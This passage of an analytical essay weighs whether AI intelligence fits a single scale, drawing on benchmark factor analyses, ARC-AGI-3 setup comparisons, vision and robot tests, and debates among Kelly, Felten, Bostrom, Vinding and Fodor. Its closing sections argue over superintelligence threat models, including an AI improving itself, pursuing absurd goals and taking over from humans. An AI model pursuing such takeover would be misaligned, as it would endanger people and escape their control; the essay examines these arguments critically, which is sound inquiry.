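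Burnham gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Scores would rise together in either world. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on long computer tasks didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

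Later results make that pattern look less like chance. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimating a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), also from Epoch AI, uses this method and reports that most generations of Claude models have done better at software than their general scores would suggest. Their weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

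Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with a score of 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. So neither model is better at both, although Astra leads overall. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

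These gaps are small compared with progress over time. Astra's two specialised scores differ by six points, while GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the general index. One number is therefore a good guide to which of two models a generation apart is better at most tasks, but it is little help in choosing between the best models of the same month.

### Has the general factor shrunk?

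In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute argues that the general factor among AI models has weakened. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but 58 percent of the possible scores were missing, so the main results come from smaller sets. For 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Krakauer then split the models by period, using four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

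| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 percent coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was emerging, with long reasoning at one end and broad recall at the other. But the last row covers only four models. Four models can differ along at most three independent directions, however many tests they take, so their first component is bound to look large. It would average about 60 percent even if their scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated, so we can't tell from the 64 percent whether the general factor had weakened slightly or vanished. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor.

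A more informative comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods. In it, the share fell from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer attributes this to companies trying different designs and specialising in code or reasoning. Another possible cause is that the older benchmarks had become too easy. When most models get nearly everything right, the remaining differences come partly from luck and mistakes in the questions, which lower the correlations even if no model has specialised.

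Krakauer also subtracts the general component from the scores. The remainders correlate at −0.24 on average, which he reads as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, the subtraction alone would produce almost the same figure. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so subtracting the component is much like subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders then add up to roughly zero for every model, and if they vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. Some pairs of remainders still correlate positively, with competition mathematics and graduate-level science at 0.59 and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, so some benchmarks do seem to share more than the general factor.

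### Growth, shared data and the choice of tests

None of these analyses shows that AI models have a general ability, because at least three other things can make scores rise and fall together.

Growth over time can by itself make benchmark scores correlate. Suppose that models average 30 percent on each of ten tests in one year, 50 percent in the next and 70 percent in the third. Within any year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and scores on different tests are uncorrelated. The yearly averages then have a variance of 267, and the scores within a year have a variance of 100. If we pool all three years, any two tests correlate at 267/367, or 0.73, and the first component accounts for 75 percent of the variance, even though there is no general factor among models of the same year.

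Krakauer checked for this by subtracting the average improvement over time from each score. That cut the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent, so growth inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it. The correction doesn't remove differences in size, though, because companies often release small and large models at about the same time. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found a factor that accounted for 85 percent of the variance among language models and correlated at 0.48 with their size. A bigger model may do better at both law and chemistry because it can store more about each, even if learning one doesn't help with the other.

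Shared training data can have a similar effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If one company collects twice as much of it as another, its model will train on more chemistry, law and code. Its scores in all three will probably be higher, much as two of Thomson's tests correlated because they drew on the same pool of small abilities.

The result also depends on which benchmarks people choose. If eight written tests all correlate at 0.9, and two tests of controlling a robot correlate with nothing else, the first component accounts for 73 percent of the variance in all ten tests. Leaving out the robot tests raises it to 91 percent. Developers add to the problem by training their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Even among tests that a language model can take, rankings can differ. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025)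 compared results on the ARC-AGI puzzles with LMArena, which ranks models by human preferences, and found that models with higher scores on one didn't always have higher scores on the other.

Burnham proposes testing models on an unusual task that they couldn't have been trained for, and checking whether the results still follow the general factor. This would be a better test than another mathematics benchmark, but outsiders don't know what companies trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

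### GPT-3 or a self-driving car

In 2023, the writer Scott Alexander defended the idea of general intelligence in AI. He noted that scores on the mathematical and verbal halves of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72. AI seemed to him to have a similar pattern, because developers had made language models better at nearly everything by using more data and computing power, without having to design each ability separately.

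A LessWrong forum commenter argued that whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car is smarter isn't a good question. The commenter imagined a "football quotient" based on a written exam and a trial on the pitch. Among people, the two scores would probably correlate, since those who play football tend to know the rules. GPT-4 would do very well in the exam but couldn't take part in the trial, while a trained monkey might manage the trial but would fail the exam. The commenter attributed people's g factor to their similar brains and bodies, but an AI system may lack sight, long-term memory or control of limbs. One program that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft could mine diamonds but couldn't build a house because it couldn't see.

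Later data support Alexander's argument about language models. In Krakauer's collection, all 28 correlations between the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive, and they averaged 0.82. Each new generation of models has also raised scores on tests of very different skills. The cause could be one ability or many separately funded improvements, but Alexander's practical point holds either way.

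The reply was right about the limits of the comparison. All of these studies looked at language models, which take in and produce text and so are roughly as alike as people are. None included a self-driving car or a chess program, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very good in its own field. The objection about eyesight has weakened most, because GPT-6 Astra accepts images as well as text, according to Artificial Analysis, though it still produces only text. A language model could now manage more of the football quotient, but a shared exam still can't rank it against a self-driving car, which can't read the questions.

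### Separate scores for separate abilities

Some researchers would rather report a profile of several scores than a single number. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses factor analysis to replace a long list of benchmark results with a few underlying skills. This keeps more information than an average, but the skills still depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

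In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead begin by rating the questions. They wrote 18 sets of marking criteria, each of which rates how much a question demands of one kind of ability or knowledge. A question about a rare chemical might demand a lot of knowledge and hardly any reasoning, while a logic puzzle might do the reverse. They then compare these ratings with the questions a model gets right to build a profile of its abilities. They profiled 15 language models on 63 tasks and used the profiles to predict results on new questions, including kinds not among the original tasks.

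Zhou and colleagues rate each question by what it requires, so their scales don't saturate as models improve. This is an advantage over the ECI, where a benchmark's difficulty depends on how other models did on it. Someone still had to choose the 18 scales, but people who care about different tasks can use the same profile without first agreeing on weights.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring *generality*, meaning how widely and reliably a model performs, instead of intelligence. They note that two models can have the same average score when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. To tell them apart, they divide 1 by the spread of a model's successes over different levels of difficulty. But if one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none above, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none above, the formula gives the weaker model a generality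 of 1.22 and the stronger one 0.43. Generality measured this way would need a separate score for ability alongside it.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues combined a profile with a total in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted the broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence into ten domains:

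| Group | Domains |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and schooling | General knowledge; reading and writing; mathematics |
| Thinking and memory | Reasoning about new problems; working memory; storing long-term memories; retrieving them |
| Senses and speed | Vision; hearing; speed |

The list covers several types of input and the speed of thought, but not bodily movement. Each domain counts for a tenth of the final percentage. In 2025 the paper scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. Those totals are now mainly of historical interest, but GPT-5's scores in individual domains show that its average hid large differences. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

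Equal weights are simple and easy to check, but they let strengths in some domains make up for a complete failure in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories would score 90 percent, the same as a system that scored 90 percent in every domain. Only the second could learn a new job over several months, because the first would retain nothing new from one day to the next.

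## The same AI model with different inputs, outputs and tools

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but how much an AI model remembers also depends on the software around it. Testers always connect a model to the questions through a *test setup*, which consists of software, tools, prompts and an input format. They can change the setup without changing the model, which they can't do so cleanly with a chimpanzee. If the score then changes by more than chance would explain, the setup caused the change. This helps testers work out whether a failure lies in the input, the output or the algorithm.

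### Games with and without a memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game to work out how it behaves and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a model that wins only by trying everything scores badly. The model receives each frame of the game as text and replies with an action.

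In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two setups differ in what the model keeps between actions. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes, like a person playing chess who forgets, after every move, any thought they hadn't written down. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning, the text it produces for itself before answering, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

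*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

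In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both setups on private games. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

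Astra did better with its memory intact and no private reasoning than with the standard setup at maximum effort. Oddly, in the standard setup, a little reasoning gave a worse score than none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible notes, which the standard setup keeps.

Astra received the same text and could make the same moves in both conditions, so its lower scores come from a difference in the stored information available to its algorithm. ARC Prize switched on two features together, keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation, so the figures can't separate their effects. Astra could still have written down what it needed, so the standard score partly measures how well a model chooses what to record.

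ARC Prize defends the standard setup on those grounds, and thinks an AI with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games in that setup. It also wants to compare companies fairly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in the summer that ARC Prize had replied to OpenAI that ARC Prize's official scores leave out settings specific to one provider.

The choice of setup can change which model comes first. Another of Mowshowitz's reviews, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup. That put it nearly nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But Astra leads by 100 to 97.7 in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the setup.

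### Easy questions about pictures

In ARC-AGI-3, a model doesn't have to interpret images, because it receives the frames as text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of things most people find easy, includes many questions about pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

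Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. An original qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple, that ordinary people could solve it, and that it would look absurd for a leading model to get it wrong.

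Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best gave the right answer 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variations, their average fell to 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent.

Some drop is unavoidable with a stricter standard. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The five best models also got at least one answer right in every family when they had four chances, so they had the ability each time but didn't use it reliably.

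Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The models received the pictures but failed to interpret them correctly, like Klee's person with the ears of a bat, who hears the echoes and can't interpret them. In the nine-cell grid, this is a fault in the algorithm, not the input. It could arise early, when the model turns the picture into an internal description, or later, when it reasons about that description.

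There is some evidence for the early stage. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text, which makes sense if the models had already lost the information. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on a different set of visual puzzles by cause. It attributed 53 percent to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faces, 41 percent to failing to infer something the picture only implies, and 5 percent to faulty logic. When five or more models got the same puzzle wrong, typically 80 percent of them did so for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports that models are consistently weak at seeing what people see easily. It excluded ambiguous questions so that errors would reflect perception rather than misunderstanding.

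The 73 percent is a share of the errors, though, not an error rate. If most of the questions involved pictures, most of the errors would too, even for a model that handled pictures as well as text. A cleaner experiment would give the same model each question twice, once with the picture and once with an accurate written description. If the model failed only with the picture, the problem would be its vision. ARC-AGI-3 offers a rough version of this experiment, since GPT-6 Astra tracked positions and moving parts almost perfectly when it could read them as text. But the games and the picture questions are too different for a proper comparison.

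### Giving a language model a body

Controlling a robot changes a language model's output, and usually its input too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice episodes per task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 test scenes.

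A success rate doesn't show which part of the setup caused the 39 failures. The model may have misjudged a distance, chosen a bad plan, written faulty code or reacted too late. To find out, researchers have to change one part at a time, and experiments with real robots come closer to doing this.

In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot in different ways. When Astra looked through the cameras and directed the movements itself, it succeeded 90 percent of the time on the harder of two tests. When it could only choose from a menu of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded 25 percent of the time on the easier one. The same model did much worse with more limited input and output, even on an easier task, but because both changed at once, we can't tell which mattered more.

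*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, reports that in other trials GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The article attributes the failures to poor control of contact and force, which seems to be a problem of output. A missing input could also produce them, because a person fitting a puzzle piece uses touch to feel the edges catch.

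Speed is easier to identify as the cause. When Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot, it had to issue 50 commands per second. It couldn't produce them that fast, and the robot ran for only five seconds. In the arm trials, Astra only chose where the gripper should go, and ordinary software worked out the angle of each joint. When an octopus reaches, its brain similarly sets the direction, and the arm controls its own unrolling.

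### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this mixture of strengths and failures from AI. They reject the linear model of intelligence, in which AI progresses from narrow systems that do one thing to human-level general intelligence, and then to a superintelligence that beats people at nearly everything. The philosopher Susan Schneider had already argued that AI needn't pass through a humanlike stage, since chatbots far exceed people at some tasks but struggle with others that seem basic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the scale itself is an artificial construction.

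They propose instead a definition like Legg and Hutter's, but without the weights that would produce a single score. A system's intelligence is more general the more kinds of goals it can reach by using information, and the more kinds of environments it can reach them in. There is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. People are narrow too, because almost any plan of ours would fail in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust.

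They call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. The resemblance can be in what a system does or in how it does it. An octopus's intelligence is less familiar to us than a dog's, but it is still partly familiar because an octopus also has to find food and a mate. AI has neither our architecture nor our evolutionary history, so they expect it to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make.

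Chilson and Schwitzgebel caution against treating such errors as proof that a system understands nothing, as critics of AI often do. If intelligence were one scale, confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle would put a system far below us. But they point out that people have blind spots too. We fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a mind that didn't, and nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence. They are equally cautious about successes, such as an AI's high score on an IQ test.

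This argument is persuasive about isolated errors, but not every failure is a harmless blind spot, because by their own definition a system becomes less general as the range of goals it can reach shrinks. An error matters more when it spoils more tasks. Miscounting steaming mugs once in thirty tries spoils very few. Mowshowitz's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra is more serious. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted, a weakness that could affect almost anything a person asks it to do.

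### Whether the gaps will close

Someone who favours a single scale can reply that the odd gaps exist because AI has improved faster at some things than at others, and that the weaker abilities will catch up. ARC-AGI-3 strongly supports this reply.

| 2026 | Model | Official or standard setup | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
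| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reports an even lower score of 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The headline scores rose from 7.8 to 99.9 percent between July and September. Part of that rise came from the change of setup, but about 55 points came without it.

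Robots have improved quickly too. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best system could reliably complete 17 percent of the tasks in five sets of robot tasks in August 2025, 25 percent a year later, and 43 percent three months after that. Performance on tasks that need precision showed no measurable progress for a year and then improved sharply, so the failures with the puzzle piece may already be out of date.

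AI models seem to be getting better at the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions in May and June because models of that time had got them wrong, and by November the best models were right at least 96 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because a question qualified if five models made just one mistake in 20 tries between them, so the older models may also have scored quite well.

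Particular gaps do close, often within months, but the pattern of abilities doesn't necessarily become humanlike. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even once it could solve the games. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It went from far below people to well above them without spending long at their level, roughly as Schneider predicted.

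Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict more boldly that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from AI's. In February 2026 they gave interpreting everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as examples of tasks that were hard for AI, and most of the failures in the autumn's tests still involved one or the other. At the current pace, though, both could stop being hard for AI within a few years, and the prediction would then need new examples, which a determined tester may always be able to find. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the robustness of Astra's game-playing ability the key unknown, and suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Counting how often such problems come up in ordinary work would test Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction better than another collection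 of trick questions.

### What belongs to the model

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that only an agent together with its context has that disposition. The context can include the surroundings, other agents, language and technology. If GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3 percent with one setup and 100 percent with another, they would attribute neither score to the model alone.

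Barack and Jaegle use the example of a battery, a wire and a socket. Together these are disposed to light a bulb, because if someone screwed one in, it would light. If any part is missing, the others can't light a bulb, so the disposition belongs to the whole. An agent's success usually depends on its context in the same way, since changing the context would change the performance. They conclude that intelligence is tied to a context, particular to a task, and not comparable between agents on a common scale.

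On this view, tools are part of what a test measures. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup that let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, added the rules of combat and then a model of the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no such help, not even a notepad. The testers did remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so in that respect the adapted setup is closer to their situation than the standard one.

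But we still need to know what the agent contributes. A company choosing between two models for the same software wants to know which will do better in it. Barack and Jaegle's own example leaves room for this. They grant that the battery has its own disposition to produce a current, and an electrician can check a battery without a lamp. Replacing a flat battery makes the bulb light, and replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 percent without the adapted setup. If intelligence belonged only to the whole, we couldn't explain why changing the model made such a difference.

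The objection succeeds, but it doesn't show that a model adds a fixed number of points to every setup. Keeping its memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 81 at low effort. We can't divide its 98 percent at low effort into a share due to the model and a share due to the memory, just as we can't divide a room's area into a share due to its length and a share due to its width. We can still say how much a better model would add to a given setup, as we can say how much an extra metre of width would add to a room of a given length.

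We can also compare models across several setups, as we would compare minds across several abilities. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol whether or not its reasoning was kept, so it is the better player of these games in either setup. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 when reasoning was kept, but worse when it was discarded. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore ranks higher if we compare each model's best score, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would for a paralysed patient, but Fable 5.2 is the better choice for a user whose software discards a model's reasoning.

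## Whether "smarter than humans" has a meaning

If two AI models can swap ranks when the software around them changes, it may seem hopeless to ask whether any AI is smarter than people. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thought the question had no meaning. His April 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* responded to people such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who feared that AI might far surpass human intelligence and endanger humanity. Kelly listed five assumptions behind this fear and countered each with what he called a heresy.

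| Assumption | Kelly's heresy |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| AI will have a general-purpose intelligence like ours | People don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| Silicon can hold a human intelligence | Cost will limit how closely other materials can imitate human thought |
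| Intelligence can grow without limit | Its dimensions are finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly supports the first heresy with examples of animals and machines. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel, and says that no evidence supports such a ranking. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but both are very bad at most of what people do. The second heresy is that human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so it sits in a corner of the space of possible minds. Kelly expected AI to fill other parts of that space with hundreds of new kinds of mind. Many would exceed us in some respects, but none would be general purpose.

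Kelly's premise that intelligence has many dimensions holds up well. Primate species do show a general factor of intelligence, which Kelly doesn't mention, but nobody has placed an octopus or a calculator on it. The problem is his inference from this premise that "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

### From many dimensions to no comparison

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre. He points out that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true. It would have to outperform us, but it wouldn't have to be like us or limitless.

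Felten splits the first heresy into two claims. He leaves open whether machine intelligence will always have many dimensions, but rejects the claim that "smarter than humans" would be meaningless if it did. His example is playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, and hitting with both accuracy and power. Every major league center fielder dominates Felten, in the sense used here, because they are far better than he is at all of these skills. We can therefore call them better center fielders than Felten without weighting the skills.

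Kelly's essay depends on the same idea. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which means that no AI will dominate us. That prediction can be true or false only if dominating us has a meaning.

One of Felten's readers objected that we know which skills make a center fielder, but don't know the components of intelligence nearly as well. This is a better objection than Kelly's. Felten might explain computer security better than every major-league player, but that wouldn't make him a better baseball player, because the game determines which skills count. We have no similar way to decide which skills count toward intelligence in general.

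The phrase "smarter than humans" suggests comparing minds on the mental tasks that people do. A machine that did all of these better than us would be smarter than humans, even if squirrels were still better at finding acorns. The list of these tasks is long and its boundaries are unclear, but it is far shorter than a list of everything any mind could do. The comparison is also one-sided, because it ignores any skills the machine has that people lack.

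The phrase also leaves open which humans it refers to. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* accepts that no general measure works across all possible minds, and looks at how widely people differ on particular tasks. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800. During those decades, whether a program was better than humans at chess depended on who was playing it. "Smarter than humans" could therefore mean better than a typical adult at everything on the list, better than the best specialist at everything, or better than all of humanity working together with its tools. Felten expects machines to pass us gradually, in one dimension after another, so there would be no single day when they became smarter than us.

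### Bostrom's three forms

Kelly criticised Nick Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a line in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom does draw one, but he defines a superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition is close to dominance but allows a few exceptions. A chapter of the book also divides superintelligence into three forms, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them.

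A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on jobs they can divide. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do things that other animals can't. These correspond roughly to the three columns of the nine-cell grid. The first mind has a faster algorithm, the second runs in many places at once, and the third has a different type of algorithm.

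The forms are good at different tasks, which Bostrom calls a difference in *direct reach*. The guide's example is finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they had a clever way to share the work. Bostrom thinks the forms have the same *indirect reach*, because any of the three could eventually build the other two.

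That last step is plausible only for minds that start out about as capable as people. Vinge's sped-up dog would have neither kind of reach. Adding more minds may also bring diminishing returns. One commenter in the reading group estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation, since scientists can absorb only so many results. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, a thousand times as many researchers do not make a collective mind a thousand times as intelligent, and Bostrom's three forms have no common unit for measuring how much more intelligent it is.

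### People, chimpanzees and lions

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. A page in its online supplement, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, answers that a single number can't measure intelligence. The page also grants that more computing power won't always make an AI smarter, and that more intelligence won't always bring more power. But it argues that people vastly outperform chimpanzees even though a single number can't measure animal intelligence either, and that an AI with limits and complications of its own could outperform us by a similar margin.

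This reply assumes less than Felten's, because it doesn't require people to beat chimpanzees at everything. Chimpanzees are better than toddlers at using a stick, yet people went to the moon. One mind can therefore be smarter than another, in the sense that matters to both, without being better at every task.

Kelly might answer that we can't assume there is much room above us. He asks why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum. For single abilities it isn't, as his own example of the calculator shows. The question is more open for combinations of abilities, but according to the supplement, brains have limitations that AI lacks. For example, Bostrom's chapter says that electronic components work ten million times faster than neurons, and that the skull limits how many neurons a person can have. The chimpanzee comparison proves that a large gap between complicated minds is possible,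 but not that AI will create one.

In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Magnus Vinding disputes the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. A clever head on a body without arms or legs would lack the tools to act on its ideas. He argues that people came to dominate other animals through upright walking, voices, skilled hands and a brain that can take in culture, and through everything that earlier generations built with these. Vinding sees cognitive abilities themselves as a collection of tools, with no "special intelligence thing" behind them. He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on countless things and that nobody expects to explode once it passes some level.

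Bostrom (2009) makes the opposing case in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book. He points out that our muscles aren't especially strong, nor our teeth especially sharp, and that every invention and scientific theory had to pass through a human mind. One of the two people Vinding was answering asked whether lions would beat us in a world full of tools made for lions. Vinding thought they might, if they had powerful armour, for example. That seems right about a single fight, but lions couldn't design or repair the armour, so within a few generations the advantage would return to whoever could.

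Hands and voices clearly helped humans become powerful, but they are a weaker reason to doubt that AI could surpass us, because an AI doesn't have to repeat our history. It can learn from our books, use our computers and, increasingly, control robots. If most of our power lies in tools and culture, a machine that can use them gains much of that power. Vinding replies that everyone else would have the same tools, and that a technologically advanced society would be harder to take over. He may well be right, but his reply concerns whether an AI would succeed in taking over, and we can only ask that if we can compare its abilities with ours.

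### One word in three senses

James Fodor accepts that the word "intelligence" can have a meaning but accuses Bostrom of using it in different senses at different points. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), Fodor finds three senses in Bostrom's book: the whole range of human cognitive abilities, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. He then rates how plausible the main steps of Bostrom's argument are under each definition.

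| Step | All human abilities | One quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI rapidly improves itself | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains every "superpower", such as hacking, persuasion and research | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd goal | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It never changes its goal | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

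No single meaning of "intelligence" makes every step of Bostrom's argument likely. He models rapid self-improvement with an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate that depends on its current level, so intelligence has to be a single quantity. Fodor says that if intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, there is no such quantity. Bostrom also argues that a superintelligent mind could have an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, which requires a mind that is good at planning but lacks other human abilities. A mind with all human abilities could also reflect on moral dilemmas and the meaning of life, and Fodor finds it extraordinarily unlikely that such a mind would go on wanting only paperclips.

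A commenter on Fodor's post suggested that an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. A small example shows that this is mathematically possible. Suppose an AI has two separate abilities, programming and designing experiments, and each grows every year by half the current level of the other. It starts at 10 in programming and 2 in designing experiments.

| Year | Programming | Designing experiments | Total |
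|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 27 |
| 3 | 20.75 | 19.75 | 40.5 |

The total grows exponentially, by half every year, even though the AI has no general ability. The two abilities also converge, much as abilities become correlated in van der Maas's model of child development. So Fodor is mistaken that self-reinforcing growth needs a single quantity. But real abilities may not help each other this much. Kelly's fifth heresy gives a reason for doubt, because cells grow at their own pace and physicists can't study some particles without building a collider. If progress also depends on slow experiments, the growth in the table will flatten out however clever the programmer becomes.

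On goals, the same commenter replied that some famous intellectuals had a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy and still wanted terrible things. Being able to think about a goal doesn't guarantee changing it. This considerably weakens Fodor's "highly unlikely", though people who think hard about their goals do sometimes change them.

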